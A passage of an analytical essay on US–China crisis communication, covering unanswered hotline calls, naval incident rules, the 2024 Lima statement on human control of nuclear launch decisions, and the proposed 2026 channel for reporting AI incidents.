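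The seatbelt argument for why calls go unanswered fits Hainan best. An American surveillance plane had been flying off the Chinese coast, and a quick, friendly settlement would have made the next flight easier. The argument fits Belgrade badly because the embassy was thousands of kilometres from any American patrol near China. In the balloon episode the intruder was Chinese, and taking Austin's call would have protected no American crew. Beijing might still have refused the call to avoid creating a general expectation that it will answer, but that reason does not depend on any particular operation.

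China's refusal to answer crisis channels has not stopped American surveillance flights. They resumed about five weeks after the Hainan collision and continued throughout the break in military contacts in 2022 and 2023. Chinese leaders may still believe that a working channel would have made the flights even more frequent, and there is no good way to check.

### Waiting for the leadership to decide

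Calls may also have gone unanswered because nobody at the Chinese end was allowed to speak. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders come from the top and lower officials have little authority to make decisions. An officer who talked to the Americans without permission could be accused of being under foreign influence. It is safer to say nothing until the leadership has consulted the relevant party and state bodies and settled on a position, which can take days.

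This account predicts the Foreign Ministry's twelve-hour silence in 2001. The collision happened on a Sunday morning, the first reports came from the armed forces, and a diplomat who answered Prueher at once would have had no approved message to give him. The account also fits the drone seizure, where the Chinese crew could confirm that they had heard a message, but only someone more senior could decide to return American property.

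But Jiang was the most senior person in the system, and he refused Clinton's call himself. He may have needed his colleagues' agreement on how to treat the bombing, which could explain some of the delay. Lack of authority explains very little in the 2023 case. The Defence Ministry publicly gave its reason for refusing the call, so someone had already made the decision, and fourteen months is too long for an internal consultation.

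This explanation suggests a remedy. Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risk, for a text-only hotline on which the receiving side could acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that a warning had arrived and pass it upwards, without taking a position that the leadership might later reject. The operators of the risk reduction centres already work this way.

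A text link would have helped most in 2001 and probably not at all in 2023. It would also have to reach someone who could act, because an acknowledgement from a duty officer is of limited use if his superiors then do nothing about the message for a week.

### A dispute about who is causing the danger

Beijing's own explanation is that instability comes from Washington's refusal to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and to respect what it calls its core interests, above all Taiwan. On this view, discussing how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet distracts from the question of why the American ones are there. Signing a code of conduct would be worse, because it could make the American operations look legitimate.

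This explanation covers all three refusals, because taking each call promptly would have meant discussing how to calm the situation before agreeing on who was at fault. In 1999 Clinton wanted to describe the bombing as an accident, and Jiang would have had to respond before he had decided whether to accept that. In 2001 China demanded an apology and an end to the surveillance flights. In 2023 China's Defence Ministry complained about the atmosphere and blamed the United States for shooting the balloon down.

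This explanation fits every refusal so easily that it may be too flexible. It also has to account for the call that China accepted and for how the Soviet Union behaved. Soviet delegates also blamed American bases and patrols for the danger, but their government installed the hotline and answered it.

Freeman and McFarland suggest that the US–China relationship differs from the US–Soviet one in the balance of power and in fear. Hu argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were military equals, whereas China is weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open. The superpowers also had what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, which gave both an urgent reason to clear up misunderstandings. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that China has put secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

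The 2020 call supports the point about fear. Chinese officials thought an American attack might be close, and they wanted to hear from Milley. After the balloon was shot down, neither side expected an attack within hours, so China's leadership could show its anger by refusing to talk, at little risk. One success and one refusal are thin evidence, but they fit the earlier model, which requires a government to at least think unintended war is possible. Beijing may not have thought so in 1999, 2001 or 2023.

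Some Chinese strategists go further and see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining leverage, including by escalating. Freeman and McFarland cite a body of Chinese military writing, more than two decades old, that takes this view under the heading of "effective control" of crises. A leader who wants the other side to worry has a reason not to answer its calls. However, published doctrine is an uncertain guide to what leaders do, and in 1999 and 2001 Beijing was reacting to events it had not planned.

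The causes probably worked together. Lack of authority best explains delays of hours, and the political dispute best explains refusals that lasted for months. The seatbelt argument better explains why China has been slow to agree to rules than why it does not answer. Washington can reduce the delays by changing the equipment and the procedure. It could resolve the political dispute only by giving up the operations or its position on Taiwan, which no American government has been willing to do.

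Freeman and McFarland therefore recommend channels that Beijing is less likely to suspend. Their main precedent is the quiet talks that American and Chinese diplomats held from Eisenhower's presidency until 1971, although neither government recognised the other. The talks were reportedly often little more than shouting matches, but they are said to have lowered the risk of war at several points. Freeman and McFarland also recommend Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. The Pentagon learned of Chinese fears through such contacts in 2020, before Milley's call. Both writers have a stake in this recommendation because they used to work for the U.S. Institute of Peace, which supported such exchanges until the government shut it, but the 2020 case is still a good argument for Track II dialogue.

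### Whether an agreement on the 1972 model would help

INCSEA reduced dangerous encounters between the US and Soviet navies despite deep disagreements between their governments, so it seems an obvious model for the United States and China. American opponents argue that the two cases are too different.

The opponents' most serious argument is about the law of the sea. China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast in which it controls fishing and seabed resources. The United States says warships and surveillance planes have the same freedom there as on the high seas. INCSEA applied to the high seas, and Washington and Moscow broadly agreed on where those were. A Chinese version would have to cover the zone, where most encounters take place, and opponents expect Beijing to use every negotiation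 and yearly review to press for limits on American operations.

The 2014 US–China memorandum on encounters is the best reply to the concern that safety rules would legitimize US patrols, because it sets rules for ships without affecting either side's legal position on the exclusive economic zone. Beijing can still call a patrol illegal while its captains follow the rules for meeting it.

Opponents also point out that Chinese harassment is deliberate, so rules against carelessness will not stop it. Much Soviet harassment was deliberate too, and some of it ended after the Americans complained at a review. But INCSEA could not prevent a collision that Moscow had ordered to defend a territorial claim, as off Crimea in 1988. Many Chinese interceptions concern territory or the zone, so a larger share of them may resemble that case.

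Another objection is that a formal agreement would present the Chinese navy as the equal of the American one. This was more persuasive fifteen years ago. China now has more warships than the United States, and refusing to sign an agreement would not change that. The Soviet navy's desire for status also helped INCSEA survive.

The objection that has held up best is that China often presses its claims with coast guard vessels and fishing boats, while the 2014 rules apply only to the armed forces. The 1973 protocol to INCSEA protected civilian ships from warships but did not restrain civilian ships. A new agreement would have to include at least the coast guards, and a government that uses fishing boats because it can deny directing them has little reason to accept rules for them.

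A new text might add little, since rules already exist. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of USS *Decatur* near a reef in the Spratly Islands, four years after the two governments had agreed on how ships should behave. The maritime meetings with China have also been easier to disrupt than the INCSEA reviews were. In December 2020 the American command in the Pacific complained that Chinese officers had not turned up, and the Chinese navy blamed the Americans for trying to impose an agenda. Beijing then cancelled the 2022 meetings over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A review on the 1972 model that both sides attend whatever else is happening would be worth more to the United States than stricter rules.

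### The military memorandum of September 2026

Military contacts improved after Trump returned to office. Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025, and yam News reports that they talked for about 75 minutes and agreed to maintain direct channels. In the summer of 2026, an American defense official told guests at the Chinese embassy that Washington was repairing a "once-broken" channel and wanted it to last "regardless of broader strategic dynamics" (Smith, in *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). Around the start of September, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, met Yang Zhibin, the commander of Chinese forces facing Taiwan, in the first contact at that level in two years.

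Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The official Chinese list of results had eight numbered items, one of which included the new channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a sentence below the list promising that the two armed forces would sign "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The sentence sets no deadline and does not describe what the memorandum would contain.

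Washington said less than Beijing about the promised memorandum. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) attributes the promise to China's Foreign Ministry, and yam News reports that the American list of results left it out. The omission is odd because American officials had been asking for better crisis communication for more than twenty years. The Taiwanese commentary took this long-standing interest as a sign that the two sides would sign soon.

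US and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth session of their crisis communication working group. The American account, summarised in *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (Newsroom America, 2026), mentions "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, but no memorandum. Ten days later, a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman quoted in *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (Global Times, 2026) spoke of carrying out what the presidents had agreed and avoiding miscalculation.

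Washington may be causing the delay this time. On 15 November, the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks (*США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, 2026). The negotiators reportedly hoped to finish before the presidents met again in Shenzhen. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but it would explain why Washington left the memorandum off its list.

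Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. At a three-way meeting with Putin that day, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms. American and Chinese naval officers held their yearly maritime talks in Shanghai the same week. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published on 20 November, describes all these meetings but doesn't mention a signature, so the memorandum was apparently still unsigned.

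Signing the draft would be the easy part, since the two governments already have many such texts. The negotiators could improve on those by requiring each side to acknowledge urgent messages within a fixed time, even before it has a substantive reply, and requiring the working group to keep meeting when other contacts stop. Neither government has said whether the draft includes either requirement.

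## The 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions

At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The presidents signed no document. Their agreement consists of the statements that appear in both governments' separately published accounts of the meeting.

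### The American and Chinese texts

The White House readout placed the nuclear sentence between one on the need to address the risks of AI systems and make them safer and one on the need to develop military AI prudently. China's main readout includes only the nuclear sentence of the three. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both readouts in English side by side. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer account by a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers all three points. Xinhua, the state news agency, also ran a two-sentence English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

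| Text | Nuclear decision | Risks of AI | Caution about military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | Human control | Yes | Yes |
| China's main readout | Human control | No | No |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview | Human control | Yes | Yes |
| Xinhua's short English report | Human control, "instead of AI" | No | No |

The Foreign Ministry published the language on AI risks within a day, so the main readout probably omitted it more for length or emphasis than because of disagreement.

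Neither government's official sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI. Taken literally, either would also rule out an automatic trigger that contains no AI. The context makes clear that the subject is AI, particularly in the Chinese original, as reported for Xinhua by Han Mo and Yang Yijun (2024), where the nuclear clause comes at the end of a long sentence about governing AI.

### How the two governments reached the sentence

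The United States had already made this commitment in 2022, when it joined Britain and France in telling the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar pledge. That October, the Biden administration included a corresponding prohibition in its national security memorandum on AI, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

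American and Chinese experts had also been discussing military AI since 2019, in a Track II dialogue organised by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early rounds. The participants worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, because two governments can agree to the same phrase but mean different things by it.

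The dialogue let people close to both governments spend several years testing ideas such as human control over nuclear launch without committing anyone. It probably made the Lima sentence easier to draft, but neither government has published records showing that its negotiators took the wording from it. The Americans could equally have arrived at the wording by shortening their own 2022 pledge. Brookings has continued this kind of exchange, and its *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) gives an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do next.

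The official talks contributed less. Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from China's science, industry and internet agencies.

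The two delegations came to discuss different problems. The Americans raised the safety of advanced systems and what they called China's misuse of AI. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to take the lead on AI and protested against American restrictions on their technology industry, which Washington had already said it would not negotiate. Yang, whose job was managing relations with the United States, was better placed to protest against export controls than to compare methods of testing a model. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again under Biden. According to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, the talks are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions.

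The two sides therefore reached agreement while preparing for the Lima summit, and Beijing has not explained why it agreed. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to join a declaration from a conference in Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not discuss China's motives and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did. Xi may have agreed in Lima because he could affirm the principle there as Biden's equal, whereas the Seoul text was a multilateral document shaped largely by American allies.

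### What the sentence covers, stage by stage

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which governments order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence concerns one stage of it, the decision to use them.

| Stage | What happens | Where AI could be useful | Under the Lima sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars collect signals | Removing noise, pointing sensors | Allowed |
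| Warning | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack | Identifying missiles, predicting targets | Allowed |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader | Ranking options, forecasting the enemy's response | Allowed |
| Decision | The leader orders an attack or declines to | Choosing in the leader's place | Ruled out |
| Transmission | Staff verify the order and send it to the crews | Finding a route around damaged links | Allowed, if the system cannot originate an order |
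| Delivery | Crews launch, and the weapon flies to its target | Guidance, avoiding defences | Allowed once a person has ordered the attack |

The American, British and French pledge of 2022 is broader because it also covers "informing" a decision, which includes warning and advice, and "executing" it, which includes transmission and delivery. Neither that pledge nor the Lima sentence keeps AI out of those stages, but only the pledge requires a person to take part in the critical steps.

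The statement also does not define "human control." The term might cover a president who has time to question the evidence, one who has four minutes to accept a machine's recommendation, or even a decision that a person made years earlier. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to allow retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. As usually described, it let a few officers in a bunker send the launch order if leaders had switched the system on in a crisis, its sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and its links to the high command had gone dead. If AI replaced those officers, a government could still argue that the leader who switched the system on had made the decision.

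### The false alarm of September 1983

The false alarm that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov chose not to escalate began shortly after midnight, when a Soviet satellite reported a single American missile. Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow that received the satellite's data. Within minutes the system reported four more launches and rated the warning as highly reliable.

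Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had been taught that a first strike would be massive, and the system showed only five missiles. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, though any missiles would still have been below their horizon. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. He later said he had been about 50 percent sure. Investigators eventually concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

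Historians disagree about how close the incident came to causing a war, because other officers would have reviewed the warning before it reached the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. But Petrov's job was to assess the warning, not to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence would therefore allow a government to replace him with software that passed the alarm up the chain of command, as long as a person like Andropov still made the final decision.

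Software might do better than Petrov's satellite did. A modern system could compare several kinds of sensor at once and recognise reflected sunlight from thousands of earlier examples. It would have more trouble with a fault that nobody had seen before, as this one was. Petrov's best argument came from asking what an American president would be trying to achieve with five missiles, not from the satellite data. An AI system might be built to consider that too, but its designers could not test it against real nuclear attacks of the kind it is meant to detect, because there have been none.

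### What Washington and Beijing still disputed

The two governments had not agreed on when either might use nuclear weapons. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use them first, and in 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT adopt a no-first-use treaty. The United States has refused to promise this, partly for its allies' sake.

The same question of first use had reduced the 1973 US–Soviet agreement to vague principles. The Lima sentence avoided it by addressing who decides to use nuclear weapons but not when they may be used. An American official could read "the decision to use nuclear weapons" as including first use, while a Chinese official could read it as retaliation only.

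A no-first-use promise does not remove the danger of a false alarm either. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning, before an attacker's warheads land. A Chinese leader who launched on a false warning would start a war while believing that China was retaliating.

They also disagreed about China's arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in mid-2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. China replied that the United States, with a stockpile of about 3,700, should cut its own arsenal first. China had suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In July 2026 it tested a missile over the Pacific. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) links the test to continuing uncertainty about why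 China is expanding its forces.

The two governments also disagreed about the danger from AI. In Lima, Xi objected to American controls on advanced chips, which Biden defended as necessary for national security. Sullivan worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything about AI or nuclear weapons. He did not think that anyone was about to give a machine control of nuclear weapons.

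Two years later, the American position had changed more than the Chinese one. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the presidents' contrasting positions at their November 2026 meeting. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, called Chinese models "dangerous" because hackers were using them in cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead.

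### A norm, an empty promise or the wrong target

Sullivan defended the sentence as a starting point for the two governments to work towards other ways of reducing nuclear risk. A public principle can have some effect even without enforcement. An officer in either country who opposes automating a launch decision can point out that the president has rejected it, and a government that changed its mind would have to explain why. Perry World House suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. It has just launched a project to find such measures, so it has an interest in being optimistic, but the Lima statement is evidence for its view, because Beijing accepted it in the same year that it broke off broader nuclear talks.

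A sceptic could object that the two presidents gave up nothing. Leaders rarely want to hand their most important power to a machine, and Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of it. In the model used earlier, the statement's c is close to zero, which explains why both presidents could accept it, but its d, the share of clashes it would prevent, may also be close to zero.

China's refusal in Seoul suggests that Beijing saw some drawback in agreeing to the sentence. Its officials had long resisted discussing nuclear weapons with Washington while their arsenal was so much smaller, and they may have feared that agreeing to one sentence would lead to demands for more. That drawback is small compared with those of the observation posts of the 1960s, but it may explain a year's delay.

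The promise could also become harder to keep. Faster missiles would shorten the time for a decision, and a government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might be tempted by an automatic response, which the promise would forbid. But neither side could check whether the other was complying. A captain could photograph a breach of the 1972 naval rules, while nuclear command software is among a country's most closely guarded secrets.

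The most persuasive critics think the sentence addresses the wrong problem. They worry that a leader may keep the final decision but base it on what machines report and recommend. Something similar has already happened with conventional weapons. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew controlled the decision to fire but had about a minute to make it. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

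A better warning system might make this problem worse. Suppose a system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years and leaders would act on one in a hundred of them. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. Now suppose AI cuts convincing false alarms to one a century.

| | False alarms a year | Share that leaders act on | Yearly chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
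| Old system | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| AI system, leaders as sceptical as before | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI system, leaders trust it more | 0.01 | 20% | 0.2% |

With these invented figures, AI makes a mistaken launch ten times less likely if leaders stay sceptical, but twice as likely if its good record persuades them to act on one false alarm in five. If they act on one in ten, AI leaves the risk unchanged. Nobody knows how often real leaders would act on a false alarm, though Petrov's decision shows that people do not always defer to a machine. Both governments would be complying fully with the Lima sentence in every row.

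Covering this risk in a joint text would be harder. Washington and Beijing would have to say which uses of AI in warning and advice they considered unsafe, and describing their present systems would reveal secrets. Each could do more by itself, for example by requiring two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack and by including false alarms in exercises so that officers and leaders practise doubting the system.

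### Its standing in 2026

Sullivan had no assurance that the next administration would honour the statement, and it attracted little attention for most of two years. On 15 September 2026, two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, wrote to President Trump before Xi's visit to Washington. They asked Trump to get Xi to commit to keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Xi had affirmed almost exactly that to Biden, so the request suggests that the lawmakers did not think they could rely on a statement from a previous president's summit.

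The September summit produced the AI incident channel but no announcement about nuclear launch. Bessent then reported a broader understanding from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

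Bessent's version implicitly covers nuclear launches, since they are major military operations. It also covers conventional attacks, which the Lima sentence did not. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because a person who approves whatever appears on a screen is involved without being in control. Bessent was also describing the agreement from memory in a television interview.

The Chinese account differs again. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor military decisions, and it presented the point as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the presidents. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The principle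 has therefore survived a change of American president, but neither government has published a reaffirmation of the original sentence, and their texts match less closely than in 2024.

Russia has not joined the Lima statement. Its published nuclear doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, which implies human control but contains no commitment about AI. Russia has also opposed wider efforts to set rules. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to call for further exchanges on military AI, with Russia and the United States both voting against, according to the United Nations. China did not vote against the measure and was not one of the five states that abstained.

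On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the record of its *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapon state opposed it or abstained. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted against it, and the US delegation attacked the other resolution as a step towards centralised global control of AI.

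A year after affirming human control in Lima, Washington and Beijing declined to support a resolution demanding it. The resolution asked for much more than the Lima statement had. It covered whole systems rather than one decision, and it applied "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Its preamble calls elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. Supporting the resolution would have meant endorsing the view that the danger comes from the weapons themselves. Washington had faced a similar choice with Moscow's disarmament package in 1962.

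## The US–China channel for AI incidents: what is agreed and how it could work

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create an AI incident channel, a link reserved for warning the other government of a serious accident or malfunction. They did so while each government was accusing the other of behaving badly over AI. The channel requires more of them than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which did not require either government to change what it was doing. A government that uses the channel may have to admit that an AI system from its own country has caused harm in the other.

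### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

The two presidents discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Relations over AI were already poor. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026).

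On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, similarly accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusations groundless. Nine days later, PBS News wrote in the headline of *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

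Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries had established the AI dialogue and might next meet in about two months. He said the United States had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, described the exchanges as part of trade consultations. According to a CCTV headline four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in 2024.

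At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments announced the dialogue and the channel over the next two days.

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent described his plans for the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

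The presidents then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. It does not mention the AI dialogue or the channel. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

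It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month, in a photo caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026). Neither government is known to have opened the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

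### Two texts and two names for the technology

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese Foreign Ministry posted its English list of results the next day. The table compares their passages on AI, using the American wording reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording from the Ministry's list.

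| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

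The two passages are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, the American text would not cover an ordinary software agent that broke into a power company, while the Chinese text would. Bessent and the White House use the term for advanced AI in general, so the difference probably has no practical effect for now. It could matter later if an official wanted a reason not to report an incident. The negotiators could prevent this by defining an incident by what happened, and each side could then keep its own name for the technology.

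The difference between "by" and "in" November may also matter little, but "by" makes the American promise easier to fulfil. A conversation between the presidents, or even one held in October, could satisfy it.

### What the two governments have not settled

The announcements omit details that an operator would need: which incidents to report, who receives the warning, how soon that person must respond, and what each government must do next. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes found the same gap seven weeks later and added that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel.

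The Cold War agreements were also incomplete. The 1963 hotline memorandum, for example, did not define an emergency, but it specified the equipment, so operators could run the link while diplomats still disagreed about its purpose. The AI channel has a stated purpose but no known equipment or operators.

A two-month delay is not itself a bad sign, since the Cold War channels also took months to set up. Moscow accepted the hotline in April 1963, and technicians exchanged trial messages in late August. The risk reduction centres opened six and a half months after the signing. On a comparable schedule, the AI channel would be working by about April 2027.

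A reporting threshold is harder to choose for AI incidents than it was for missiles. On 20 September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. That wording lets the sender judge which incidents qualify, as the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents did. A threshold based on facts would make it harder to keep quiet about an embarrassing incident. For example, each side could promise to notify the other whenever it learned that an AI system operated from its territory had entered a computer network in the other country without permission.

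Governments will also care about the number of notices. In the model used earlier, a low-burden measure was worth 20 units a year to the worried government and 1 unit to the sceptic. Suppose each notice does the sender 0.05 units of harm through embarrassment and disclosed secrets. The worried government would then tolerate up to 400 notices a year and the sceptic only 20. If a few serious cases provide most of the benefit, both governments do best with a threshold high enough to exclude routine faults.

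The talks have not yet dealt with staffing because economic officials have led them. Their lead may be an advantage, since trade teams have reason to keep meeting even when the armed forces have stopped. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts could make stability more durable, according to ABC News. But the channel also needs staff who can interpret network logs at any hour, which treasury officials cannot do. The American end might fit better in the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which already has a duty staff and experience with cyber notices. China's end would need people who could reach both its cyberspace regulators and its leadership.

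### Designs for a channel

Some of the ideas predate the present talks. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on INCSEA, mainly to cover uncrewed military ships and aircraft. If a drone swerves towards a rival's ship, the ship's crew cannot tell whether an officer ordered the manoeuvre or the software malfunctioned. Rules for such encounters, and a way to discuss them afterwards, could keep the rival from mistaking a malfunction for an attack.

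Christian Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) proposed a dedicated link over which one government could explain a dangerous AI malfunction to the other. A hotline can be used for accidents that the drafters of a code of conduct did not foresee. But a code works without a telephone call, and Beijing has often left American calls unanswered.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy supports the notification system that Washington proposed in 2026. He told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US–China mechanism designed specifically for AI crises. He said the two sides would not need to establish strategic trust first, because the system starts from vulnerabilities they share. He would add designated contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures, so that each side could clarify facts and intentions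 early.

In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article cites a Chinese participant in the negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article says they should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It also calls for discussing AI in a wider framework with more countries.

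Yuyuan Tantian proposes starting with a common classification of AI risks, arguing that the two sides cannot coordinate while they define a major risk differently. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack.

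LaRoche is right that an operator needs criteria, but requiring a common theory of AI risk would demand much more. A similar demand stopped the 1958 conference on surprise attack, while the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices had no such requirement. A short list of reportable events would be closer to the 1988 approach. It would miss some dangers, but the United States and China could add to it at later meetings, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the risk reduction centres.

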